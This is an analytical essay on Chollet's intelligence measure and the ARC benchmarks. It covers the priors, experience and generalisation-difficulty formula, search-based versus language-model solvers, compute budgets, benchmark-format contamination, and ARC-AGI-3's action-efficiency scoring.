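Training a language model and writing grid operations by hand both put knowledge into a solver before it attempts a puzzle. Chollet built ARC on a definition of intelligence that discounts such knowledge. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, he argues that a developer can make a system skilled at almost any task by coding in a solution or training it on enough examples. He therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system gains skill at new tasks, relative to the knowledge it starts with and the experience it gets.

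Chess is Chollet's main example. In the 1970s many researchers thought that chess required the whole range of human reasoning, so a program that played well would teach them about the mind. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, but researchers learned little from it beyond how to build a chess program. Similarly, Chollet argues that if an engineer works out how to solve one kind of IQ-test question and writes the solution as code, the program's correct answers reflect the engineer's intelligence rather than the program's.

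Chollet illustrates skill gained from data with a lookup table that stores situations with the right response to each and treats a new situation like the most similar one it has stored. The table could master any video game for which a developer can generate unlimited examples, but it would be no better at handling anything unfamiliar than it was at the start.

### The formula

Chollet measures knowledge by the length of programs. *H*(*s*) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces *s*, and *H*(*s*|*x*) is the length of the shortest program that produces *s* when it can use *x*. If *x* already contains most of *s*, the second number is small. Let *Sol* be the shortest program that solves a task well enough, and let *IS*<sub>0</sub> be the system before it has seen the task. Three quantities follow:

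- priors: *P* = (*H*(*Sol*) − *H*(*Sol*|*IS*<sub>0</sub>)) / *H*(*Sol*), the share of the solution that the system has at the start;
- experience: *E*, the share that new and relevant information supplies during training, added up step by step;
- generalisation difficulty: *GD* = *H*(*Sol*|*Train*, *IS*<sub>0</sub>) / *H*(*Sol*), where *Train* is the shortest program that does perfectly on the training examples. This is the share of the solution still missing when both that program and the starting system are available.

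The intelligence of a system over a range of tasks is then

*I* = average over tasks of *ω* × *θ* × Ex[*GD* / (*P* + *E*)]

Here *ω* is the value the tester places on the task and *θ* is the required level of skill. Ex is the average over possible courses of training, counting those that don't reach the required skill as zero.

Chollet explains the generalisation term, the least intuitive one, with three points on a line: −0.75, labelled false, and 0.15 and −0.1, both labelled true. A system given only the first two points could adopt the short rule "true if greater than zero", which fails on the third. A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one labels the third correctly. A task has high generalisation difficulty when the shortest program that fits the examples needs a lot of changes before it works on the test, so a solver that always picks the shortest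 fitting program can do well only on tasks with no generalisation difficulty.

Suppose a task's shortest solution is 100 bits long and two solvers both find it. The first has operations that supply 80 of the bits, and the second starts with 30. The demonstrations supply the rest, so *P* + *E* equals 1 for both. Given its own knowledge and the shortest program that fits the demonstrations, the first solver is still 5 bits short of the solution, and the second is 40 bits short. If *ω* and *θ* are both 1, the task adds 0.05 to the first solver's total and 0.40 to the second's, before averaging, whereas an ARC leaderboard would give each solver one point.

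No general method can find the shortest program for a given output, so nobody can calculate *I* exactly for a real solver. Chollet calls it impractical to quantify prior knowledge fully, and recommends comparing only systems that start with similar knowledge. He also says ARC doesn't measure the generalisation difficulty of its tasks, which he hoped to estimate later from how well people did on them.

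He offered the definition as a useful guide for research and did not expect everyone to accept it. One speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his paper, agrees that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all people ordinarily mean by the word. The practical objection matters more for ARC, because nobody can compute the quantity he defined, so a contest can't score it.

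### Developer-aware generalisation

ARC handles the problem of prior knowledge mainly by keeping tasks secret. Researchers usually test a system on examples that were not in its training data. Chollet uses the term "system-centric generalisation" for success on such examples, which ignores what the developer knew. He wanted ARC to test "developer-aware generalisation", which is success on tasks that neither the system nor its developer has seen before. ARC Prize likewise says it keeps tasks hidden because people who know the problems in advance may encode their own intelligence into the solution.

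Keeping the test tasks secret does not control for how a system was prepared. On the semi-private tasks in 2024, Wind's program scored 17% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 14%, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Wind had listed steps the puzzles might need, such as cropping and mirroring, and the program found new combinations of them. Nobody wrote such a list for Claude, but its developer trained it on a vast amount of human writing and code. ARC Prize notes that many leading models have learned from GitHub, where the public evaluation answers and past contest programs are available.

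Under the formula, Wind's operations and Claude's training both count as priors, because both were in place before the first demonstration pair. Knowledge that is irrelevant to the puzzles hardly counts, so Claude's French doesn't lower its rating, but any practice on coloured grids does. Anyone can read Wind's code and list what it contains, but there is no comparable way to list what a language model knows about grids. We therefore can't tell from equal scores which of the two made better use of what it started with.

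| Quantity | How the contest treats it |
|---|---|
| Demonstration pairs for each task | The same for every solver |
| Guesses for each test input | The same for every solver |
| Computing while solving | Limited, in hours on Kaggle and in dollars on the open leaderboard |
| Developer's knowledge of the hidden tasks | Kept low by secrecy, though repeated scores give hints |
| Hand-written operations | Not measured |
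| Training data and computing before the contest | Not measured |
| Generalisation difficulty of each task | Not measured |

Chollet had meant to control experience more tightly than this. His benchmark guidelines advise against tasks for which a developer can generate new data at will, and he thought ARC tasks would be hard to generate this way. Hodel's generators and later language models proved him wrong, and the ARChitects trained their 2024 entry on hundreds of thousands of generated examples. The guidelines also exclude systems with much more built-in knowledge than people are born with. Applied strictly, that rule would have excluded Wind's program and every language model.

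### Whether the brute-forceable tasks carried a signal

ARC Prize concedes that the tasks that brute force could solve were poor evidence of progress, but it defends the overall design. ARC scores stayed low while language models grew enormously between 2020 and 2024, then jumped when reasoning models arrived. *ARC-AGI-3* adds that models without such reasoning still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026. On this account, the puzzles distinguished a new ability from more memorised text. Chollet described o3 in those terms in December 2024, crediting it with "novel task adaptation ability never seen before in the GPT-family models" (quoted in Willison, 2024).

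If, as conceded, the 49 private tasks that the 2020 teams solved between them are uninformative, only a score above 49% must include an informative task. Wind's 21% and Liukis's 40% might include none. The ARChitects' 53.5% must include at least four or five of the other 51. Any of these solvers may have solved more informative tasks than this minimum, but their scores can't show it.

Under Chollet's own formula, ARC Prize seems to concede too much, because generalisation difficulty depends on the solver as well as the task. A puzzle that Wind's operations reduce to a three-step search may require a lot of generalisation from a person, or from a network that starts without those operations. The 913 teams solved the 49 tasks using operations they chose with ARC in mind, so the tasks are weak evidence about programs built for ARC. They could still be informative about a system that nobody had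 prepared for ARC.

The jump in late 2024 is also harder to interpret than ARC Prize's account implies. Greenblatt had already raised GPT-4o's score on the semi-private tasks from 5% to 43% by adding long prompts and a program checker, without changing the model. So a score depends on what people build around a model as well as on the model itself. The o3 preview's score did reflect something new, but because the model had trained on ARC tasks, the score alone doesn't show what caused the improvement.

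### Accuracy and abstraction

Mitchell doubts that solving the puzzles demonstrates abstraction. In *On the “ARC-AGI” $1 Million Reasoning Challenge*, she compares Greenblatt's system to a chess computer that looks many moves ahead. Good human players search far less, because they recognise what kind of position they are in. She writes that "the better one is at abstraction, the less search one has to do," and that she would be disappointed if ARC were solved mainly by brute-force search within its own narrow domain. She raises the same doubt about the MindsAI team's test-time training.

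Her remark suggests counting the candidates a solver tries as a rough test. By that count, Greenblatt's system, with about 8,000 programs per task, looks much closer to how people work than Wind's program, which generated millions of pieces. But ARGA, a hand-built solver, needed no more candidates than Greenblatt's system, because Xu and colleagues had given it rules for skipping unpromising operations. A short search can therefore reflect the programmer's insight. In a language model, each candidate may also take a lot of computation, which the count leaves out.

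ConceptARC gives her position firmer support, because solvers often handled an idea in one of its puzzles and failed on the same idea in another. The best reply comes from the same line of research, in which Beger and colleagues found that reasoning models usually stated the intended rule when they got a text puzzle right. On pictures, the models sometimes stated the rule and still drew the wrong grid. Accuracy can therefore overstate or understate what a solver understands, and it is better evidence when solvers are also asked for the rule or tested on it in several settings.

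Mitchell and Chollet also disagree about whether it matters how a solver reaches its answer. It matters to Mitchell because she is interested in humanlike abstraction. Chollet's definition specifies no mechanism, so a search program with a few very general operations would rate highly on his formula if it solved new tasks from two or three examples, however many combinations it tried.

### Learning within a prompt

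Before Greenblatt's experiment, Chollet had said that language models fail because they are "frozen at inference time" and learn nothing from the task in front of them. In *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, Greenblatt argues that his result makes it impossible to hold all three of these claims:

1. Solving about half of the public evaluation tasks requires at least a little learning on each one.
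2. Choosing among some 6,000 candidate programs is not learning in the usual sense.
3. Language models never learn while they are running.

He argues that the choice among programs can't explain most of the success, because 6,000 random Python programs would solve no puzzles. GPT-4o's guesses must already be close to the right program, and when a puzzle has a new rule, they can be close only if the model has learned something from the demonstrations.

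The first claim is the weak point, as Greenblatt recognises. A solver might do well on ARC without learning anything of interest, by searching a set of hand-written operations or by training on a huge number of similar puzzles. Wind's program scored 39% on the public evaluation tasks with a fixed set of operations, only 11 points below Greenblatt's system. Greenblatt thinks this worry applies much less to GPT-4o, which nobody built for grid puzzles. He notes that the argument would fail if the model had memorised many of the answers, though its 43% score on the semi-private tasks makes that unlikely.

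Some readers objected that Greenblatt had done part of the thinking himself, since he wrote the worked examples and divided the grids into objects. He compared this to teaching. People also learn to program from others and use tools, and few would say that their teachers do the work for them. The comparison is partly fair, but under Chollet's definition a teacher's help would count as knowledge or experience, so a solver that needs more of it should be rated lower.

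Much of the remaining dispute is about the word "learning". Chollet's 2019 framework requires a system to update its internal state in response to data, but that state need not be a network's weights. A model that reads three demonstrations and then writes different code arguably qualifies. Greenblatt calls such learning much weaker than a person's, and attributes part of the gap to poor vision and careless coding, including frequent errors of one cell. His experiment is good evidence that GPT-4o could adapt a little to an unfamiliar puzzle, but it shows little about how far that ability extends.

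### From recombination to memorisation

In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Chollet described program search and language models as two ends of a single range. He said a search program has very few building blocks and combines them deeply, while a language model has memorised an enormous number of small programs and combines them only shallowly.

This explains several of the results. Wind's program failed when a task needed an operation it lacked. Early language models had plenty to draw on but rarely combined it correctly for a new rule. Both kinds of solver scored only a few per cent in early 2025 on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which combine several interacting rules. Systems that draw on a large store and also search should then do best, and Frieder's agents, which write and test programs, fit that expectation.

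The size of the store and the depth of the search can vary independently, but the range ties them together. The o3 preview had a language model's store of knowledge and used as many as 57 million tokens on a single task, so it sits near neither end. Test-time training is also hard to place, because it changes the store while the solver is working. Two scales would describe these systems better than one, although it is unclear how to measure the depth of a search inside a neural network.

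The idea also puts Chollet's position closer to Greenblatt's than their exchange suggests. If language models recombine what they know, even shallowly, then they adapt to new tasks a little, and the question is how much. We can't answer that from an ARC score without a record of what the solver knew and how long it searched.

### Why a score needs a budget

Chollet's formula leaves out computation. He considered efficient use of information the most useful measure for research at the time, and mentioned computation, time, energy and risk as factors that others could add. The formula gives the same rating to a program that finds the answer in ten attempts and one that needs ten billion, if both began with the same knowledge and saw the same demonstrations. An objection to brute force therefore needs a different basis, which ARC Prize provides in its contest rules.

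The budgets have differed enormously. In 2024 a Kaggle entry used about $10 worth of computing, while the open leaderboard allowed up to $10,000.

More computing usually raises the score, by an amount that depends on the system. The larger o3 run used 172 times as much computing as the smaller one and scored about 12 percentage points higher, a gain of 1.6 points per doubling. On ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize (2025) tested a system by the company Poetiq that repeatedly revises the answers of Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The model alone scored 31% at $0.81 per task, and Poetiq's system scored 54% at $31 per task. That is about 4.4 points per doubling of cost, though part of the gain must come from the revision method.

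Extra computation can also be wasted. *ARC Prize 2025* describes one ARC-AGI-1 task that Gemini 3 Pro solved with 96 tokens of reasoning. Gemini 3 Deep Think, which reasons for longer, used 138,000 tokens on the same task, about 1,400 times as many.

For these reasons, ARC Prize plots scores against cost per task. Cost is a rough measure because it depends on what a company charges and leaves out training. Greenblatt also thinks that strict budget limits hide useful warnings about what AI will soon be able to do. He argues that a system that can do a job today at ten times the cost of human labour will probably do it far more cheaply within a few years, so tests should allow generous budgets. Publishing the budget with each score serves both his purpose and ARC Prize's aim of rewarding efficient methods.

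### Signs of training on the format

The hidden tasks were meant to prevent memorisation, and as far as anyone knows, their answers have not leaked. But training can prepare a model for a type of puzzle without showing it the test. *ARC Prize 2025* calls this knowledge overfitting, and its main evidence is a test of Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt contained grids of digits and did not mention ARC or colours. The model still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta in its working, the colours ARC assigns to those digits.

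The model had evidently seen a lot of ARC material, enough to recognise the format from the digits alone. But ARC's colours appear all over the public web, and a person who had read about the contest might also use them, so this isn't evidence that the model knew any hidden task. ARC Prize can't tell whether the exposure was deliberate, and doesn't know how much it raises scores.

*ARC-AGI-3* describes how such preparation could work on a large scale. A model invents new puzzles, tries to solve them, checks its answers automatically and trains on the successful attempts. After millions of rounds, its training would cover the space of likely puzzles so densely that a hidden puzzle would seldom differ much from one it had practised. In Chollet's terms, *P* rises, *GD* falls, and the model needs to adapt less to get the same score.

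Familiarity with the format probably helps the leading models, but the two experiments described earlier don't suggest that it explains most of their scores. GPT-5.2 lost 14 points when Beger and colleagues replaced the digits with symbols, and Nguyen and Trinh's generated puzzles did not help NVARC's network.

Mitchell anticipated this kind of problem in 2024. She cited Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target, and proposed changing the private tasks continually. ARC Prize took a similar view in January 2026, when it said that closing the remaining accuracy gap on the first two puzzle sets was mainly an engineering problem, but that the efficiency gap still called for new ideas. The Kaggle entries that passed 85% later that year support the first claim, but their budget of about 42 cents per task casts some doubt on the second.

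### ARC-AGI-3 and the next version

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the fixed examples with small games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and has up to seven kinds of action, with no instructions or stated goal. It has to find out what the actions do, work out how to win, and apply what it has learned to later, harder levels.

The score depends on how many actions the player needs. If a person with a good result finishes a level in *h* actions and the AI takes *a*, the AI earns (*h*/*a*)<sup>2</sup> for that level, up to a cap. An AI that takes 100 actions where the person took 10 gets 1% for the level. Later levels carry more weight. This score is much closer to the 2019 definition than a count of solved puzzles is, because each action is a piece of experience, and trying everything blindly takes many actions. Chollet proposed a similar measure in 2019, which would score solvers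 by how much feedback they needed before they got a task right every time.

The designers also tried to make special preparation less useful. They published only 25 games, kept 110 hidden, and made the hidden games different from the public ones. The official leaderboard excludes harnesses (software added to guide a model through a task) and systems built for the benchmark. Claude Opus 4.6's results on two games show why. On one, it scored 0% alone and 97.1% with a harness from Duke University, while on the other it scored 0% both ways. The harness evidently contained a strategy that suited the first game but didn't help with the second.

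Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can still reason for as long as it likes between them. ARC Prize therefore still has to report cost separately. It also still can't see what a company trained its model on. Leading models scored below 1% at launch, though later models have scored higher.

ARC Prize regards the gap between AI and people as changing, so it makes new versions of the benchmark and plans ARC-AGI-4 next. It keeps looking for tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. Chollet proposes that artificial general intelligence will have arrived when nobody can create such tasks any more, which no score on a single version could show.
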